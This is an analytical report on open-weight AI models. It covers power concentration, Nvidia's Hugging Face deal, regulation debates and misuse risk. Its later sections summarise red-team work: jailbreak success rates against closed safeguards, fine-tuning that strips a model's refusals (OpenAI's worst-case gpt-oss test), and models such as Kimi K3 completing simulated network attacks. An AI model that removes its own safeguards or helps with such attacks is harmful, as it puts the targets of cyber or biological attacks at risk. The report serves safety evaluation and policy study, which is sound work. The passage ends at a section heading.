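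Kasia Odrozek, who gave the talk with Baack, thinks communities should seek a say over training data. Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 builders of open data sets to write shared guidelines, including that people who created the data should have some control over its use. On the Mozilla Data Collective platform, data providers choose who may use their data and for what purpose.

Giving a community this kind of control can require less openness. Odrozek argues that when a weak community shares everything without restrictions, stronger parties can exploit it. A company could, for example, take freely shared recordings of a language and sell the community a product made from them. Te Hiku's protective licence gives Māori speakers more control over the technology than free publication would, but only because outsiders have to ask permission.

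## The case that open AI disperses power

A community can gain control over its own speech model while the largest AI companies stay as powerful as before. Many advocates of open AI hope for more than that. They argue that publishing models keeps a few companies or governments from using AI to dominate everyone else:

1. If only a few people own advanced AI, they could dominate everyone else.
2. Open models put comparable ability in many hands.
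3. The many holders then restrain one another.

People can accept one of these claims and reject the next, and several prominent figures in the debate do.

### Competition and domination

The mildest version of the argument concerns markets. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Nvidia's chief executive publicised in July, argues that when many organisations can build on a strong model, developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application makers all face more competition. Prices then fall, the gains from AI are not "concentrated in a few hands", and customers are less likely to get locked into one provider. The letter also warns that if society relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

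More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the effort, which aimed to head off limits that the US government might impose on open weights. Many signatories profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and CoreWeave rents such chips out. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell closed models. This suggests that they do not expect open weights to cost them much, but it is weak evidence, because signing a letter takes little effort and both companies also publish open-weight models.

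Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a similar economic case to a US House committee in June 2023. He said open-source AI spreads the gains by letting hundreds of thousands of small companies build with it.

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is mainly about political power. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, was responding to proposals to require a licence for training the most powerful models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a model will never cause harm, because it is a general-purpose tool. A regulator who insists on that guarantee would have to withhold the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service. The companies' own staff would still have full access, and could study the model, fine-tune it and use it to build a better one. If AI became very powerful, rivals, governments and criminals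 would do whatever it took to buy, build or steal full models, while everyone else would have only the restricted service. Howard fears a return to a feudal society in which computing power is "owned by an elite few".

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that AI could help a small group hold on to power. He points out that rulers have always needed many people to do their surveillance, management and fighting, and those people could refuse. AI could do much of this work, and robot soldiers would not need to be persuaded that a war was just. OpenAI was already serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar technology could let a board of five control a country.

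Buterin also asked in nine Twitter polls whether people would prefer one organisation to have a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls are weak evidence of what the public wants, because they were small and Buterin's followers are hardly typical.

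Some people who sell closed models also accept that AI could concentrate power, so the dispute is mainly over whether publishing weights can prevent it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that AI tends to concentrate power "structurally", because models improve as more computing is used to train them. According to Fortune (2026), he qualified this by saying that it is very different from a future with only one or a few AI companies. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) is gloomier, and suggests that the few organisations able to afford the largest systems may capture all the economic value they generate.

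### What stays concentrated after a release

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that open AI mostly can't disperse power. In a working paper quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they warn against assuming that the promises of open-source software apply to AI. A programmer can improve source code on an ordinary laptop, whereas AI depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". A company that publishes its model's weights still has its chips, data and access to customers. In a later version, published in *Nature* in 2024, they examine models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power.

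Open AI models can be compared to solar panels. A household with a panel on its roof can make electricity without anyone's permission, but it depends on a few large factories for new panels. Still, a town full of solar panels limits what the electricity company can charge.

The July letter itself gives Widder and her colleagues some support. Its signatories ask the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing and to invest in shared training data, which they would have less reason to do if open weights alone were enough.

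Training a leading model has also become much more expensive. In 2023 Howard put the cost of GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, which he thought even the smallest company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He wants more open research, and complains that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can hardly get the computing they need. Howard had hoped that gamers would pool their home computers to train open models, but pooled training runs are still tiny compared with those for frontier models.

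Revenue is also concentrated. Closed models took about 96 per cent of it in the mid-2025 OpenRouter figures mentioned earlier, and earned six times as much as open models for the same amount of activity. Revenue is a poor measure of usage, but it matters for power because it pays for the next model.

Large customers often buy directly from closed laboratories rather than through OpenRouter, and companies that run open models on their own computers may pay the developers nothing. Counting both groups would probably leave closed models with at least as large a share of revenue as they have on OpenRouter.

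### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Distribution may soon become more concentrated as well. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

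Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of Nvidia's effort to increase its control over AI software and tools. But Nvidia could benefit even if it keeps every promise. As Fortune (2026) explains, a strong supply of open models gives customers alternatives to the closed laboratories and keeps more of the market on Nvidia's hardware.

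Delangue approached Huang over the summer because Hugging Face needed more computing power, support and visibility to keep growing, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*. Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which recent reports put at about $150 million. A price that high makes most sense if Nvidia is paying for the site's position in the market. The deal is a strong example for Widder, Whittaker and West, because the community's main meeting place turned to the dominant chip maker for computing power it lacked.

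Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. In late October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). The department is also examining Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about losing access to that software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. Such inquiries can take years and often end without action.

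Nvidia could not take back the models on Hugging Face, because other people have copies. But it could change which models the site shows first, which chips its tools support best, or what storage costs. Unhappy developers could move their files elsewhere, but, as with a fork, they would have to persuade others to follow.

Other parts of the open ecosystem are also changing hands. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* reports that in August Nvidia closed a $6 billion agreement with Poolside, which builds open-weight models, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for $7.5 billion. A permissive licence doesn't prevent these deals, since it covers the model and not the businesses around it.

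### Companies that change course

The supply of open models depends on what suits their publishers. Openness was part of OpenAI's identity when it began, but in February 2023 the company reversed its position, saying "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", as quoted by Chatham House. It later published the gpt-oss models and signed the July letter. Mistral started as an open laboratory in mid-2023, kept Mistral Large closed in early 2024, then went back to publishing the weights of its large models. Meta has also gone back and forth, with Muse Spark.

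Defenders of open models can reply that none of these companies could withdraw what it had already published. By the time Meta changed course, Alibaba and Moonshot were supplying stronger models than Llama. The publishers have different motives and work in different countries, so the supply of open models does not end when one company stops releasing them.

A general retreat would be much more serious. If nobody published new weights for a year, an open model that is now three months behind the frontier would be 15 months behind. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, closed models could then handle tasks about 18 times as long as open models could, compared with 1.8 times now. Volunteers would improve the old models, but probably not enough to close much of that gap. Open models can therefore keep "comparable ability in many hands" only if new ones are released every few months.

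The argument also holds only if the strongest models are ones that people know about and can match. Amodei wrote in a July statement for Anthropic that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret for its army and security services. Publishing other models would give people some defence against such a model, but it wouldn't give them equal power.

### Price competition

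Open models may limit closed companies' power even if most customers never switch. Suppose a closed model does a job worth $10 to a customer, and an open model does a poorer version worth $8 at a price of $1. The open model leaves the customer $7 better off, so the closed provider can charge at most $3 and still win the job. That limit would fall to $1 if the open model were just as good, and rise to $10 if it couldn't do the job at all, unless another closed provider offered a better deal.

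So the restraint is strong in routine work but weak in work that only the best models can do. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Anthropic sells closed models, so he has little reason to exaggerate this.

The price evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. The fall in prices that Mozilla credits largely to open models also had other causes. On OpenRouter, closed providers earned six times as much as open ones for the same amount of activity and still kept most of the business. Some of their customers must have needed the better answers or found switching too much trouble. Competition from open models did not bring closed prices close to open ones. A better test would compare each closed provider's prices just before and after a major open release, separately for easy and difficult work.

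Competition can also restrain other terms. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* objects to Anthropic's rule that it must keep data from the use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. A customer who dislikes the rule has more bargaining power if an open model can do the same work. But price competition doesn't restrain a security service that builds its own model, because the service has no customers to lose.

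### The same model on unequal hardware

Equal access to a model need not give people equal power. Suppose Moonshot publishes a model stronger than any other, and running one copy takes eight GPUs. A university with 80 GPUs can run ten copies, while a company with 800,000 can run 100,000. Both are better off than before, but the company has gained 10,000 times as many digital workers.

If the company had built the model itself and kept it secret, publication would narrow the gap, from 100,000 copies against none to 100,000 against ten. The effect of a release therefore depends on who had the ability before. A release weakens a company that had kept the ability secret, but it can strengthen the largest owners of chips if they lacked a model as good.

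Amodei makes this objection in his August post. He writes that open weights help a little but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he means roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the companies that make the hardware.

Many small holders might still restrain a large one together. Suppose 1,000 universities can each run ten copies. They have 10,000 copies in total, a tenth of the company's. How much that matters depends on how useful each extra copy is. If a holder's power is nᵃ, where n is its number of copies, a lower value of a means that extra copies add less:

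| Value of a | Company's power | Combined power of the universities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (power grows in proportion to copies) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 5,623 | 5,623 |
| 0.5 (power grows with the square root) | 316 | 3,162 |

The company is ten times as powerful as all the universities combined in the first row and a tenth as powerful in the last, although nobody's hardware has changed.

The right value probably varies with the task. Ten copies may be nearly as good as 100,000 for checking a government's budget or explaining a contract, where one correct answer is enough. In a race to find a software flaw or build a better model, extra copies can keep helping well past ten. Howard's own argument that people with full access to a model can use it to build better ones is a problem for open models here. Once everyone has the weights, whoever has the most computing power can do the most of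 this research and may pull further ahead.

The table also assumes that the universities work towards the same goal and that their efforts add up. If they compete, or if the company can deal with them one at a time, each university faces the company with only ten copies.

### Keeping the holders in balance

Buterin also fears a small elite but doubts that many competing AI systems would stay in balance. Ethereum developers tried to prevent any one program from running too much of the network, and the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70 per cent to under 45. Buterin stresses that this took sustained, coordinated effort and did not happen through the market alone. Many ordinary markets are natural monopolies. He thinks advanced AI could be worse, because the strongest system might improve itself and get so far ahead that nothing could restore the balance.

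*Balance of Power*, a December 2025 essay by Buterin, argues that two forces used to keep the largest organisations in check, according to ForkLog's summary. Bureaucracy slowed them as they grew, and their ideas reached rivals as specialists changed jobs and competitors took products apart. Buterin thinks that globalisation, automation and proprietary systems have weakened both forces. Open weights mainly help rivals catch up, by letting them study a published model. They do little to slow a company that uses AI to grow without the usual bureaucracy.

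Buterin's remedy is "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up work on technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include better air filtration, quickly made vaccines and more secure software. He compares these technologies to Switzerland's mountains, which made the country hard to invade and so helped it keep its very decentralised government. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* links this idea to his later essay by explaining that if everyone has good defences, people have less reason to hand power to a central authority out of fear.

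Without such defences, power may not stay dispersed. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that decentralised AI could make it harder for any one group to impose a dictatorship. But if attacking remains easier than defending, someone may offer protection from the constant threat of disaster and then never give up control.

Advocates of open AI often cite Buterin, but he does not support publishing every model. In 2023 he asked whether the public might prefer banning research into extremely advanced AI and requiring the remaining models to be open source. That would give people wide access to the permitted models while barring everyone from building the most powerful ones.

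### Regulation as another way to disperse power

In his August post, Amodei was replying to Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm, Atreides Management, had signed the July letter. He called it a "false choice" to say that AI must either be regulated into the hands of a few companies and politicians or distributed widely. He argued that fair institutions can also decentralise power, and that courts may feel elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

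Amodei says that Anthropic favours rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a threshold, which Amodei puts at $500 million. Anthropic also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, so most open developers would face less strict tests. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei supports an industry body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

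Howard warned that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology could become the most powerful group in the world, and that the leading companies would try to capture it. A fixed exemption for small developers answers part of this objection because it gives officials less discretion than a licence would. But someone still has to set the threshold, design the tests and decide who has passed, and the largest companies can afford the most lobbyists to influence those decisions.

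A government can also abuse the power to restrict AI. The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June fell far short of the predictable process Amodei has in mind. Buterin adds that safety rules usually exempt a government's own military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Even well-written rules for companies would do little to reduce that danger. Open weights would not stop an army either, but they would make it harder for officials to cut everyone off from AI at once.

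Rules and open weights are compatible, and neither side rejects the other's remedy outright. The July signatories accept protections against "real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They disagree mainly about timing. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. The signatories warn that premature restrictions could leave a few providers in control of the most advanced models.

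## Misuse of models that cannot be recalled

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can change its service the same day. If the model is open-weight, the company can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has a copy of the faulty one can keep using it. Most of the argument about misuse stems from this difference.

### What a publisher gives up

A closed provider sees every request and every answer. It can look for patterns of misuse, block dangerous requests with classifiers, and close the accounts of people who make them. When somebody gets past these defences, the provider can withdraw the model or improve the defences, as Anthropic did before it brought back Fable 5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers permanently lose all these options once they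 release the weights.

A licence can still forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for criminals to ignore. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

Some monitoring remains possible. Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips, so most people use it through a host, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to watch for misuse. That would catch careless people, but a determined attacker could rent chips and load the model privately, or run a smaller model at home.

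Closed models' safeguards also fail. By December 2025 AISI had found a way around the protections of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) found that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

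A closed provider makes misuse slower and riskier, but not impossible. An attacker who spends hours finding a jailbreak may lose both the jailbreak and the account when the provider notices. With open weights, an attacker who removes the model's refusals once can keep and share the modified model.

### The marginal-risk test

Critics of open models often describe what a criminal could do with one. Kapoor and colleagues reply that this proves little if the criminal could do the same with a search engine. They want to measure marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. For each kind of misuse, they propose six steps:

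1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against its framework for assessing misuse risk, and found that six had left out steps or only partly completed them. Those six may still be right about the danger, but on their own they do not show that open models increase it.

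The test gives a fairly clear result for sexual deepfakes. The threat comes from individuals and groups who make sexual images of people they know, or of celebrities, without consent. Before open image models existed, people already did this with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences mostly target distribution. For example, social media platforms remove images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across them.

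Open models have clearly added to this harm, and Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and then share it with others, who need no skill to use it. The provider of a closed image model can block requests for such images.

Misuse is hard to stop because many image models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can recall them. People could go on misusing these models even if all future ones had perfect safeguards. Websites can still take down versions made for misuse, and platforms can take down the resulting images. The main uncertainty is how well this works on small or encrypted services.

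Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk here. The group includes people from Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

The usual fear about biological weapons is that a model could help an untrained person make a known pathogen. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information beyond what the internet already provides. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to succeed in the laboratory.

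Models have improved a lot since then. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary, AISI found that AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with laboratory work they previously could not do. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons.

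These findings suggest that AI can add to the danger, but they do not show how much an open release would add. That depends partly on how well closed models' safeguards work. An open release adds little if amateurs can jailbreak a closed model that has the same knowledge, but if only experts can, it gives amateurs help they could not get from the closed one.

When developers apply the test to one release after another, they can miss the total increase in risk. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available. Ten such releases raise the chance by ten points, though each looks like a small addition. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers cannot determine from a comparison at release how much harm a model will eventually do, because people may fine-tune it later. It recommends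 setting in advance the conditions that would trigger a new evaluation.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their test covers only known dangers, and it doesn't show whether a model's benefits outweigh its marginal risk.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually check whether a model refuses unsafe requests. This check misses much of the risk of open-weight models, because an attacker can change the model before making a request.

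They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Playing this role, they made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused requests. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on problems from hacking competitions.

The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, though often by a small margin. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three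 to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. It also fell short of o3 in cybersecurity.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI published the weights after its safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

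The test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training. But it consisted of written questions and simulated tasks, and nobody tried to carry out an experiment with the model's help. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The results reflect what its researchers could do in 2025, and attackers can apply any better method they find later to the same weights.

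OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this helped by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well in biology, so the cut had made little difference.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

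*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested a more thorough way of filtering training data. In a blog post about the work, EleutherAI complains that most research on protecting open models adapts techniques from closed services, and that people can undo these techniques by fine-tuning, even accidentally. It wanted a safeguard that suited open models from the start.

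The researchers trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text that they filtered differently for each model. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4 per cent of those in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a small classifier to check flagged documents from the final stage and kept nearly half of them as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

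The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

Those 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. An attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could continue training for much longer, so filtering makes the knowledge more expensive to restore, but not impossible.

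A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Adding another kind of safeguard helped, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. This is a serious weakness now that many people connect models to the web. The tests also used models far smaller than Kimi, and harmless questions in place of questions about knowledge that would help build a weapon.

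Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with a method called GRAM. Most of the team work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module of extra weights to each layer of a model for every sensitive subject. When the model learns from a text about viruses, training changes the virology module more often than the general weights. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

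The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. A single GRAM run produced a model that the researchers could set up in five ways, with different fields removed. These versions performed much like five models trained separately on filtered data, and they resisted malicious fine-tuning well. By contrast, a model that had learned everything and then gone through a process meant to make it forget recovered nearly all the knowledge.

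The researchers repeated the experiment in virology at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion weights. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but they still knew more about the removed subject than smaller filtered models did. The widening gap is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker cares about what a model can do in absolute terms.

A publisher could use GRAM to release a model without its virology module and give the full version to vetted laboratories. Amodei mentioned the research in July as a promising way to make open models safer. But it is far from ready. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments, and Roland and colleagues still have to work out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its own products and says it may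 never do so.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot filtered cyber-related material out of the training of K3.1 Pro, a leading model, but kept general programming tasks. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and counting how often it built a working attack within three attempts. A version trained without the filter succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the filtered version for release succeeded on 81.0 per cent.

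The filter doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model was still very capable at hacking. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that its predecessor had scored only 33 on the same test. Moonshot concluded that the skill had come largely from better general training in programming.

Filtering may therefore work better for biology than for hacking, because a model can learn to write good software without much training data on virology, but hardly without data on how software fails. Moonshot's experiment does not settle this, because the company built K3.1 Pro from the existing K3 model and filtered the data only for the later stages of training.

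### Evaluations of Kimi K3 and later open models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. The Last Ones is a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. The testers ran the closed models without the safeguards that the public versions have.

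| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

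Kimi K3 was far behind the closed models, but it did complete one simulated network attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

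The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and reached a similar conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to solve a problem in the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model of any kind had solved one. K3 solved none of the harder problems, which involve finding flaws in real systems.

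Later open models are stronger. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview. In April, AISI had described Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Others should repeat the test because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Anthropic had no commercial reason to make a rival's model look as good as its own.

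Moonshot's own ExploitBench scores, reported in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, are 74.7 for K3.1 Pro, 54.4 for GLM-5.3, and between 83 and 100 for three leading closed models. The rise from K3's 32 to K3.1 Pro's 74.7 is not a precise measurement, because different testers run the benchmark differently. Artificial Analysis rated K3.1 Pro the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, and Colville notes that the model refused none of the firm's questions on safety grounds.

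Cost may matter to attackers as much as ability. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek was clearly weaker, and repeated attempts may all fail at the same step, but a criminal who can choose among thousands of targets needs to succeed only occasionally.

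There is much less public evidence about biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cybersecurity.

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of the 31 had results available by the time of release. No major Chinese developer had published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control for a leading text model. Companies may have run tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

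### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

Both sides agree that strong models help attackers and defenders. The companies behind the July open letter argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that wide access gives defenders the advantage. Moonshot makes a similar case for K3.1 Pro, saying that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that hardly anyone inspects.

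In July, Amodei set out Anthropic's position, opposing a ban on open-weight models. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals and would mainly protect companies like his from competition. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, for open and closed models alike. The requirement would have to apply worldwide, and he thinks China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

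He rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Biology worries him most. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines, as an example.

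Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. But Amodei has also warned about his own company's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

The same test could still affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model fails, its owner can add monitoring and classifiers and try again. An open publisher would have to change the model itself and show that it stays safe after others modify it. Supporters of open weights could reasonably fear that this would effectively ban the strongest open models. Amodei could answer that the stricter requirement reflects a real difference in risk.

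The evidence needed to settle the dispute depends on the kind of misuse. Open models have already made the harm from sexual deepfakes worse, so the useful question now is which defences work. Researchers could count new images and victims' reports before and after a website removes models made to produce such images, or before and after a new law takes effect.

In cybersecurity, it matters whether defenders or attackers get a new ability first, and AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find a flaw on the day the model is released, and need a month to write a fix. Each month after that, half of the organisations still at risk install the fix. If an open model that can find the same flaw appears seven months after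 the closed one, one organisation in 64 is still exposed. After four months it is one in eight, and after two months it is half.

Moonshot tries to preserve some of this time. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. In the example, a quarter of organisations would still be exposed after three months. Moonshot based the comparison on an internal test, so outsiders cannot check it.

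In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Researchers could test that assumption now by recording when attackers begin to exploit each flaw and when organisations install the fix, then comparing the periods before and after major open releases. A rise in attacks on systems without the fix would support Amodei's view. The letter would gain support if organisations with open models repaired their systems faster than attacks spread. Showing which model an attacker used will be difficult, because a private copy leaves no records with a provider.

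Researchers could estimate the biological risk without waiting for attacks by running a trial in which people without laboratory training attempt harmless procedures that require skills similar to those needed for an attack. One group would have only the internet, another a closed model with its safeguards, and a third an open model without refusals. The difference in success rates between the last two groups would estimate how much an open release adds beyond a closed one. Researchers would also need to measure how much the same models speed up vaccine development and manufacture, since a large enough gain could remove the imbalance Amodei expects.

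Even a good trial could miss a small but serious risk. If none of 100 participants succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. That would be too high for a model anyone could download, because if thousands of people tried to make a weapon with it, dozens might succeed.

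## Outside scrutiny and defence

Once a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can search them for faults without permission and for as long as they like. Advocates of open AI argue that this makes the technology safer. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published, "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." The idea comes from open-source software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people test and read a program, someone will soon notice almost any fault, and someone, perhaps a different person, will find the repair obvious.

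### Looking, understanding and repairing

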